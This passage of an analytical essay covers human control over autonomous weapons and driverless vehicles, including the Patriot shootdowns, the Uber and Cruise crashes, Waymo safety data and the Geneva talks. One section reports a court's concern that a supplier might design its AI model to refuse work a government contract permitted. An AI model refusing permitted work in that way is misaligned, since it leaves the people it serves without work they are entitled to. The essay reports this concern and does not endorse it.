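| Loss of the link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Protect crewed bases and vehicles, and may not target people | May also protect unmanned vehicles, and may target only materiel |
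| Limits within which a weapon must complete an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Waiver of the review in an urgent case | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate clause requires legal reviews |

Neither the 2012 directive nor its revision explains which levels of judgment are appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of 2012, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. Breaking Defense quotes an official saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA or the police.

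The vagueness is partly justified, because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town call for different amounts of judgment. But an engineer cannot check a design against an undefined standard, so in practice the approval procedure matters more than the phrase. The procedure at least names the officials who decide, a question Saridis had left open.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the new version should also cover the software that picks targets and sends weapons against them. An official who looks only at the drones may see 40 weapons that each attack an assigned target and overlook that software assigned all the targets.

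### Meaningful human control

Campaigners prefer a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. A coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the same year. According to Anews, the coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A commander can exercise judgment before a drone leaves its base, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still affect the attack.

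"Meaningful" was at first no clearer than "appropriate". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They counted the people and institutions around the machine as part of the system.

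The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a good reason not to attack arises, the system's behaviour must change. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. She must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible.

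Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of the attack, and a person who watches the screen and presses the button may still meet neither.

### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator approves an attack on an ammunition truck parked beside a country road. The drone is a minute away when a jammer cuts the link, and it continues towards the truck by itself. If civilians arrived now, the operator would want to call off the attack but couldn't.

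If the road stays empty, the drone destroys the truck as she intended. That result does not establish control, because the arrangement may still fail the tracking condition. The condition also concerns what the drone would have done if a bus had pulled up beside the truck, and a drone that cannot recognise a bus would have attacked anyway.

The longer the gap between approval and attack, the more likely it is that civilians will arrive in the meantime. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes, the probability that at least one arrives within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is 1 per cent for a gap of six seconds, 9.5 per cent for a minute and 99.8 per cent for an hour. An operator who approves the last six seconds of a flight therefore has nearly current information about the road, but one who approves an hour's search does not.

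Under both versions of the directive, the drone may continue to the truck its operator selected. If its designers meant it to pick another truck when the first had gone, it would be an autonomous weapon, even under the 2023 text, which has no separate rule on lost links. The bus is a harder case. The 2023 text requires a weapon that cannot keep within the operator's intended limits to stop or request her input. Without a link the drone has to stop, but it can do so only if it detects that something has changed.

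The designer could make the drone break off its attack whenever it loses the link. This would satisfy the operator's wish to be able to cancel, but the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer. The operator also had a reason for wanting the truck destroyed, and the tracking condition does not specify how to weigh one reason against another.

Whether the arrangement satisfies the tracing condition depends on what people knew. If the operator had learned in training that the drone continues for up to a minute and ignores new arrivals, one can trace the attack to her. But perhaps only the programmer knew this, and he did not know where the drone would fly, while the operator knew the road was busy and believed the drone would break off. Together they knew enough to foresee the harm, but neither did alone. Better training would solve this problem. Making the drone recognise every good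 reason not to attack is much harder, and people would first have to agree on which reasons count. The two conditions are therefore more useful for finding what is missing from an arrangement than for certifying it.

### Arguments for a human decision

The legal argument for human control starts from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Software may be able to count the people near an ammunition truck, but the military value of destroying the truck depends on the battle. That value is high if the ammunition will reach the front tonight and low if the enemy unit is about to surrender.

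The best reply is that the law places these duties on people, who can make the judgment in advance and limit the weapon to a certain area, time and type of target. This is convincing for an attack on warships far from any shipping lane, but in a town the judgment soon goes out of date, as the traffic example shows. The Red Cross has warned, Anews reports, that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit, and a commander would have to do both in advance.

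A second argument, made by the philosopher Robert Sparrow in *Killer Robots* (2007), is that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. Defenders of these weapons reply that anyone who sends out a weapon they cannot predict is responsible for doing so. This reply covers reckless commanders, but not a careful commander whose properly approved weapon kills civilians anyway. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is guilty, so the objection is really that autonomous weapons could make such cases more common.

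The argument from dignity applies however well the weapon works. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made it in a 2013 report, arguing that a machine should not kill a person when no human has considered whether that person should die. Critics can object that artillery also kills people whom no one has considered individually. Supporters can answer that a gunner at least decided to fire at that place and time, whereas a weapon that matches people to a profile kills them for fitting a description.

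People who find this argument persuasive will not change their minds because of a low error rate. But it is a weak objection to a weapon that shoots down missiles, which helps explain why campaigners ask to ban weapons that target people and only to restrict others. The distinction is imperfect, since a weapon that targets tanks can also kill their crews.

### Arguments for replacement

Speed is the least controversial reason to replace the operator. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and she needs ten seconds to check each one, she can check only six. Saridis's first condition then applies even if she is sitting beside the launcher. Both versions of the directive allow for this by exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review. But the argument does not extend to attacking a parked truck, because the attacker can usually wait.

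Jamming is a more general reason for autonomy. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned vehicles, because most crash or drift off course when they lose it. Remote control is also labor-intensive. In Ukraine, sending one small attack drone against a target typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack.

When a drone loses the link to its operator, that is mainly a reason to automate the flying. A person can choose a target, such as a truck, before the drone enters the jammed area, and the drone can then fly the last stretch alone. Software may need to take over planning and steering, but not the choice of target. This approach fails when the target is moving or hasn't been found yet. The commander then has to choose between letting the drone search and giving up the attack.

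The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it does not have to shoot first to protect itself. If Arkin were right, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and supporters of that requirement should acknowledge this.

Their best reply is that nobody has published a comparison of human and machine error rates when information is bad or an enemy uses disguises. Fear and anger explain some mistakes, but others come from bad information, which misleads machines too. An enemy will also look for disguises that fool the software, and one that fools a single drone will fool every drone with the same program. A fair test would also have to include a person working with software that warns her about civilians, because this combination might do better than either alone.

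### How operators come to accept a machine's targets

All the arguments for a human decision rest on the assumption that the human really decides. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading campaigner, examined this assumption in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). He used psychology's distinction between deliberate reasoning, which is slow and takes attention, and automatic reasoning, which is fast and takes almost none. Routine work, time pressure and distraction all make people more likely to reason automatically.

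Sharkey warned that people who reason automatically suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour evidence that confirms a belief, and ignore missing evidence. Suppose the operator's screen marks a truck as hostile. She may not consider that a water truck looks the same from above. She may assume somebody parked it under trees to hide it, when the driver wanted shade. She may notice a man carrying a box and fail to ask why nobody has seen any ammunition.

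He then described five levels of control over weapons:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement |

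Sharkey did not accept level 3, though many people would call it human control because no attack can happen without approval. He objected that a single suggestion with an "approve" button invites the automatic kind of reasoning. He thought level 2 could be acceptable if the operator had time to consider whether any target on the list was legitimate. His view fits the limited evidence from the experiments on supervisors.

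### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and either recommends firing or fires automatically. Its crews faced the same problem as a drone operator who has to approve a machine's target, although the Patriot is not an unmanned vehicle. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

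In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

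In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force that reviewed Patriot operations across the whole war found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

At this ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each missile, software that mistook one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and never missed a real missile would raise four false alarms for every true one. It would classify 99.9 per cent of the aircraft correctly, but a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong four times out of five.

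In the Tornado case, people decided to fire, but their control was nominal. They lacked the information that would have given them a reason to refuse, and their training discouraged them from looking for one. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test, the arrangement failed the tracking condition because the most important fact about the jet, that it was friendly, did not affect the outcome. It also nearly failed the tracing condition because the people who knew how broadly the software classified missiles were not operating the system.

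A fully automatic battery with the same criteria would also have fired, so the firing doesn't show that the crew should have been removed from the decision. A crew with a working data link and some practice in recognising false alarms might well have waited.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Some drones used in Ukraine can follow a target through the last part of their flight after an operator has marked it. Under the American directive, this terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the target. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides.

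It is much less clear whether anyone has gone further. CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Elsewhere it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements may rest on different definitions of full autonomy, but a government that wanted to regulate these weapons would need to know which is right. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Video of a drone hitting a truck, for example, does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

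### A supplier that set limits

In February 2026 the dispute reached the companies that supply the software. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* traces the dispute to contract negotiations over Claude, the AI model that planned two drives for the Perseverance rover in December 2025.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, both of which the company considered unsafe. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for every lawful purpose, and would not let a private company dictate military operations. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

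Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

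Neither ruling settled whether a machine may decide to kill. Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight wars. But a company does not normally have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

A supplier's refusal is a fragile safeguard because the government can buy from someone else. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the June memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September.

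### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

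The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without settling that point. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others.

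In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then write the stricter rules that the Red Cross wants without needing anyone's permission. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not bind them unless they joined it.

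## Driverless cars on public roads, from 2018

A taxi has room for a driver, so a company that removes the driver relies entirely on Saridis's second condition, that a human's presence is not justified. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) contrasts the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgment, with a 2018 framework in which the US Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver. Some states still required a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over.

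A safety driver has what Firlej and Taeihagh call direct control, because she can override the machine. Without a safety driver, people have only indirect control, which depends on how far they can trust the machine's performance. The strength of the case for removing the driver therefore depends on the evidence about that performance.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

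| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the lane to the left, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
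| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, when she was still about 107 metres away. Classification was poor, but the fatal weakness was in prediction. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no measured speed. It then either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects in her assigned class usually do, such as along a lane. The designers had also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers reported meeting such people.

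At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered about six metres between the first detection and the moment the software recognised the danger. A record of her positions, without a label for what she was, would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The decision to brake failed next. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so they programmed a one-second pause whenever the software detected an emergency. During the pause, the software checked the hazard while the safety driver was supposed to take over, but it did not alert her. After the pause, the car would brake if the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

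When the pause began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and had about 22 metres to go. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software could order, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to less than 20. But the engineers had also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

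The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. An unmodified car might therefore have saved her even with an inattentive driver.

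The safety driver was the last protection against a crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about a second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start acting to prevent the crash.

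The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. Its findings give good reason to assign much of the responsibility to Uber. The company had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. She had completed the route 73 times under automatic control. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of uneventful supervision, and the NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

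Uber had also made a smaller decision of the kind Saridis's second condition describes. Each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. After simplifying the recording, Uber gave both jobs to one person in the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash. This let the company put more cars on the road.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had removed the safety driver by the time of its worst accident. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation of the accident and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combined the timelines from both.

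On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which had nobody on board. It hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again to pull over, and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

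In the first impact, as in Tempe, prediction failed before anything else. Almost five seconds earlier, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what would happen if they collided. It stopped tracking her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her and then recognised her only intermittently.

The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. At 18.4 miles an hour, a car braking at 9 metres per second squared stops in 3.8 metres, which would have left about a third of a second for the software and the brakes to respond. The software sent its braking command only a quarter of a second before impact. Koopman notes that the car would have avoided her completely if it had responded immediately. Few people could react that quickly, but companies claim fast reactions as one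 of the advantages of driverless cars.

The car's second movement is harder to excuse. Cruise's software would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but pull over after a side impact. It located the impact using the last tracking data from before the collision, when the woman was so close that the car's own body hid all but a raised leg from its laser sensors. The software concluded that she had been beside the car, so the car pulled over, dragging her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that an error about the car's own position also contributed.

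The car moved because its perception had failed at close range. It was pulling over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop for a driverless car that cannot continue. Run-time assurance depends on having a safe action of this kind, but here the action caused further injury. The designers had treated leaving the traffic lane as safe without requiring the car to locate the pedestrian first. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

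The car stopped again 8.8 seconds after impact because it detected that its wheels were slipping. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement and causing the slip, but the software did not identify this cause. If the slip had not triggered a stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, soon enough to help if it had waited. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that requiring remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging entirely. Stationary cars block traffic, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for that, but after a collision with a person, finding out where she is matters more than a few seconds of blocked traffic.

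A human driver at the scene would have had other duties too. According to Koopman, a bystander called the emergency services, and nothing indicates that Cruise or its contractors did. The fire crew had to speak to the remote staff through the car to ask them to keep it still. The remote staff had seen and heard what happened, but Cruise initially classed the accident as minor and did not question them until its own review more than a week later.

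By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise did not point it out when it briefed regulators. The company relied on a video, which some of the regulators probably could not see properly because of poor internet connections. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars. Cruise said this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Its chief executive had cited the overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running, but that record did not persuade the regulator to trust the cars or the company.

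### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo has by far the longest record of operating without a driver. By September 2026 it served 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo itself produced the largest comparison with human drivers. The edition to March 2026 covers about 220.6 million driverless miles: 80.6 million in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta.

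Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo says the human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways. The percentages in the table are Waymo's, and the crash counts are calculated from those percentages and the reported differences between Waymo's crash numbers and the benchmark. The differences for airbag and injury crashes come from EVwire, a trade publication.

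| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82 to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77 to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

A 94 per cent reduction is a rate ratio of 0.06, or six crashes for every 100 by human drivers, and an 82 per cent reduction is a ratio of 0.18. The intervals assume that Waymo's crashes occur randomly at a constant rate (a Poisson model) and that the human rate is known exactly. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, which could matter more. EVwire reports 45 fewer serious crashes and Waymo's page reports 47, but both figures imply about three crashes by Waymo's cars.

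Waymo's results have remained stable as its cars have driven more miles. In the previous edition, which covered 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92, 83 and 82 per cent. In an older edition, it also gave separate figures for people outside cars, for whom the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco raise the most concern. It reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists.

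Figures for single cities can mislead. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars drove in Atlanta, whereas its cars had none. But cars exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 30 per cent chance (e^−1.2) of having none over that distance. The finding for serious crashes is based on data from all the cities combined.

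*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study with similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published it in July. It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places.

The main difficulty in comparing crashes by human drivers and driverless cars was that people and companies do not report the same crashes. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scrape to a car's underside on the way into a parking lot. According to Waymo, 45 per cent of its reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

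The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An inflated airbag was enough to count a crash, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22 per cent met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

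This gave Waymo a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The interval for that reduction, calculated by the same method as in the table, is roughly 59 to 75 per cent. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

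### Whose data, which roads and which driver

Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. IIHS confirms that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey called driverless cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the current reporting system could not monitor a large expansion.

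The IIHS study is a partial answer, since outsiders did the analysis but relied on Waymo's mileage and the companies' descriptions of their crashes. IIHS argues that a company is more likely than an ordinary driver to report every qualifying crash, because omissions would endanger its business. Human drivers also fail to report some crashes that the researchers would have counted, which makes people look safer than they are. Waymo would have to underreport very heavily to account for the whole 68 per cent gap, although underreporting could easily change the gap's size.

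A stronger objection is that Waymo decides where its cars drive, and a company that chose easier streets or better weather would have fewer crashes without driving any better. Limiting the comparison to the same areas removes the most obvious unfairness, such as comparing Phoenix with mountain roads in winter, but it does not establish that the cars and the human drivers used the same streets at the same hours. The results also do not extend to roads outside the comparison. A good record on surface streets, for example, is weak evidence about freeways.

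Deaths are still too rare to compare separately. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over Waymo's 220.6 million miles. The test described earlier would require 275 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo would have reached by July 2026 at more than 4 million miles a week. Three serious crashes instead of an expected 50 are encouraging, but deaths may not fall in the same proportion.

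Another difficulty is that these studies compare driverless cars with all human drivers. As Harkey pointed out, these include people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. The taxi driver whom the car replaces may well drive better than average, and automatic emergency braking in a modern taxi would help her. A rate ratio against such a driver in a modern taxi would be closer to 1 than a ratio against all drivers, but these studies don't show how much closer.

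Saridis's second condition calls for comparing the same driverless car with and without a safety driver. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes by Waymo cars under human supervision, but could not give a rate because it had no mileage for them. The safety driver in Tempe made no difference, but a safety driver in San Francisco could probably have prevented the dragging. If attentive safety drivers prevented half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, they would avoid about 78 over 220.6 million miles, or one every 2.8 million miles. At an average speed of 15 miles an hour, this is one crash avoided in roughly 190,000 hours of paid work.

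Few companies would think that worthwhile, and passengers might agree if they had to pay for it. Spending the same money on better roads or ambulances would probably prevent more injuries. The current evidence therefore makes a good case for removing the driver on the surface streets where Waymo has driven most, but not on every road or for every company.

### When the car asks for help

Driverless taxis still have human support. A Waymo car can request advice from remote staff, for instance about how to pass an obstruction. The companies have not disclosed how often their cars request help, so it is unclear whether remote help is occasional or a regular part of the driving.

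Waymo's staffing allows each car at most 84 seconds of a person's time per hour, so at least 97 per cent of the driver's hours have disappeared rather than moved to remote staff. But hours are a poor measure of the driver's importance, because a driver who spends nearly all her time following a lane may matter most in the few seconds when she recognises that a pedestrian is under the car.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that these requests had risen sharply as many cars needed help at once.

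A staff that is ample on an ordinary day can be too small on such a night. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so the 70 staff on duty can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, the total is 50 a minute, well within that capacity. Now suppose 500 of the cars are in a city whose traffic lights are out, and each sends a request at every junction, two minutes' drive apart. The other 2,500 cars still send about 42 requests a minute. If the staff answer those first, they can answer about 98 a minute from the affected city. Each car there then gets through a junction only once every 5.1 minutes, spending two minutes driving and about three standing still.

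Human drivers do not have this problem, because each can decide at their own junction. A company can hire more staff for emergencies or let its cars ask for confirmation less often. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That moves a decision from a person back to the machine, which is sensible only if the software handles a dead traffic light well without confirmation.

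In December 2025 Waymo also recalled its software because some cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children. The Austin school district reported more violations after the company updated the software. Remote staff can prevent such a violation only if the car sends them a request before it passes the bus and they answer correctly. Software that has misread the situation may classify it with high confidence and so send no request. Similarly, the Cruise car in San Francisco moved off without waiting for an answer because it had already misidentified the collision.

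Some of the driver's control has also gone to people who never see the individual car. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places the people who influence an automated vehicle on a scale from close to distant, with the driver at the close end and designers, regulators and society at large at the distant end. Uber's engineers made a driver's decision in advance when they decided that its cars would not brake hard to soften a crash. It applied to every car in the fleet, and nobody could reconsider it in the last second before a crash.

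One could test whether the machine has replaced human decision-making or the people have only moved elsewhere by asking what would happen if the remote staff stopped answering for a day. The machine has taken over the functions that the cars would continue to perform safely, while people still handle any that would stop. By this test, the machine has largely taken over steering, braking and keeping to a route. The power cut suggests that people were still making some decisions at dead traffic lights at the end of 2025. Calling an ambulance and protecting an injured person after a crash are also human work, and Cruise had not made sure that anybody did it.

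### Trouble on the freeways in 2026

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, and the student reported minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating and has not yet determined the cause. The federal road safety regulator opened its own evaluation on 28 January.

The greater setback came in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". An article in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), reports that three driverless cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. It adds that the next day, on a San Francisco freeway, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.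 The department said there had been similar incidents on 18 May.

The ban is consistent with the crash statistics. Their benchmark covers surface streets, and they do not include incidents in which a car drives among road workers without touching anyone. The department judged the risk from the repeated intrusions, which is reasonable when waiting for a measurable number of injuries would mean letting workers get hurt. A fair comparison would also require data on how often human drivers enter such zones, but the repetition since May is evidence of a fault that the company had not fixed.

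Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, while its taxis on city streets continue to run without a driver.

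## Rules for the human role in civil unmanned vehicles, 2024–2026

California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways because the company needs the state's permission to run them. A permit lets the regulator deal with the company, but the law must also define the duties of the people still involved in operating the vehicles and when they are at fault.

Lawmakers and regulators have addressed the human role in road vehicles, drones and cargo ships. Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also includes a general article on human oversight. By early December 2026 none of the four was fully binding, so there is little evidence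 yet of how they work in practice.

### Blame without control

The usual reason for requiring a person is accountability. A master or driver who knows she must answer for an accident has a reason to be careful, and investigators have somebody to question. Without a named person, a company can spread a decision over so many employees that nobody seems to have made it. Cruise's failure to point out to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco may be an example.

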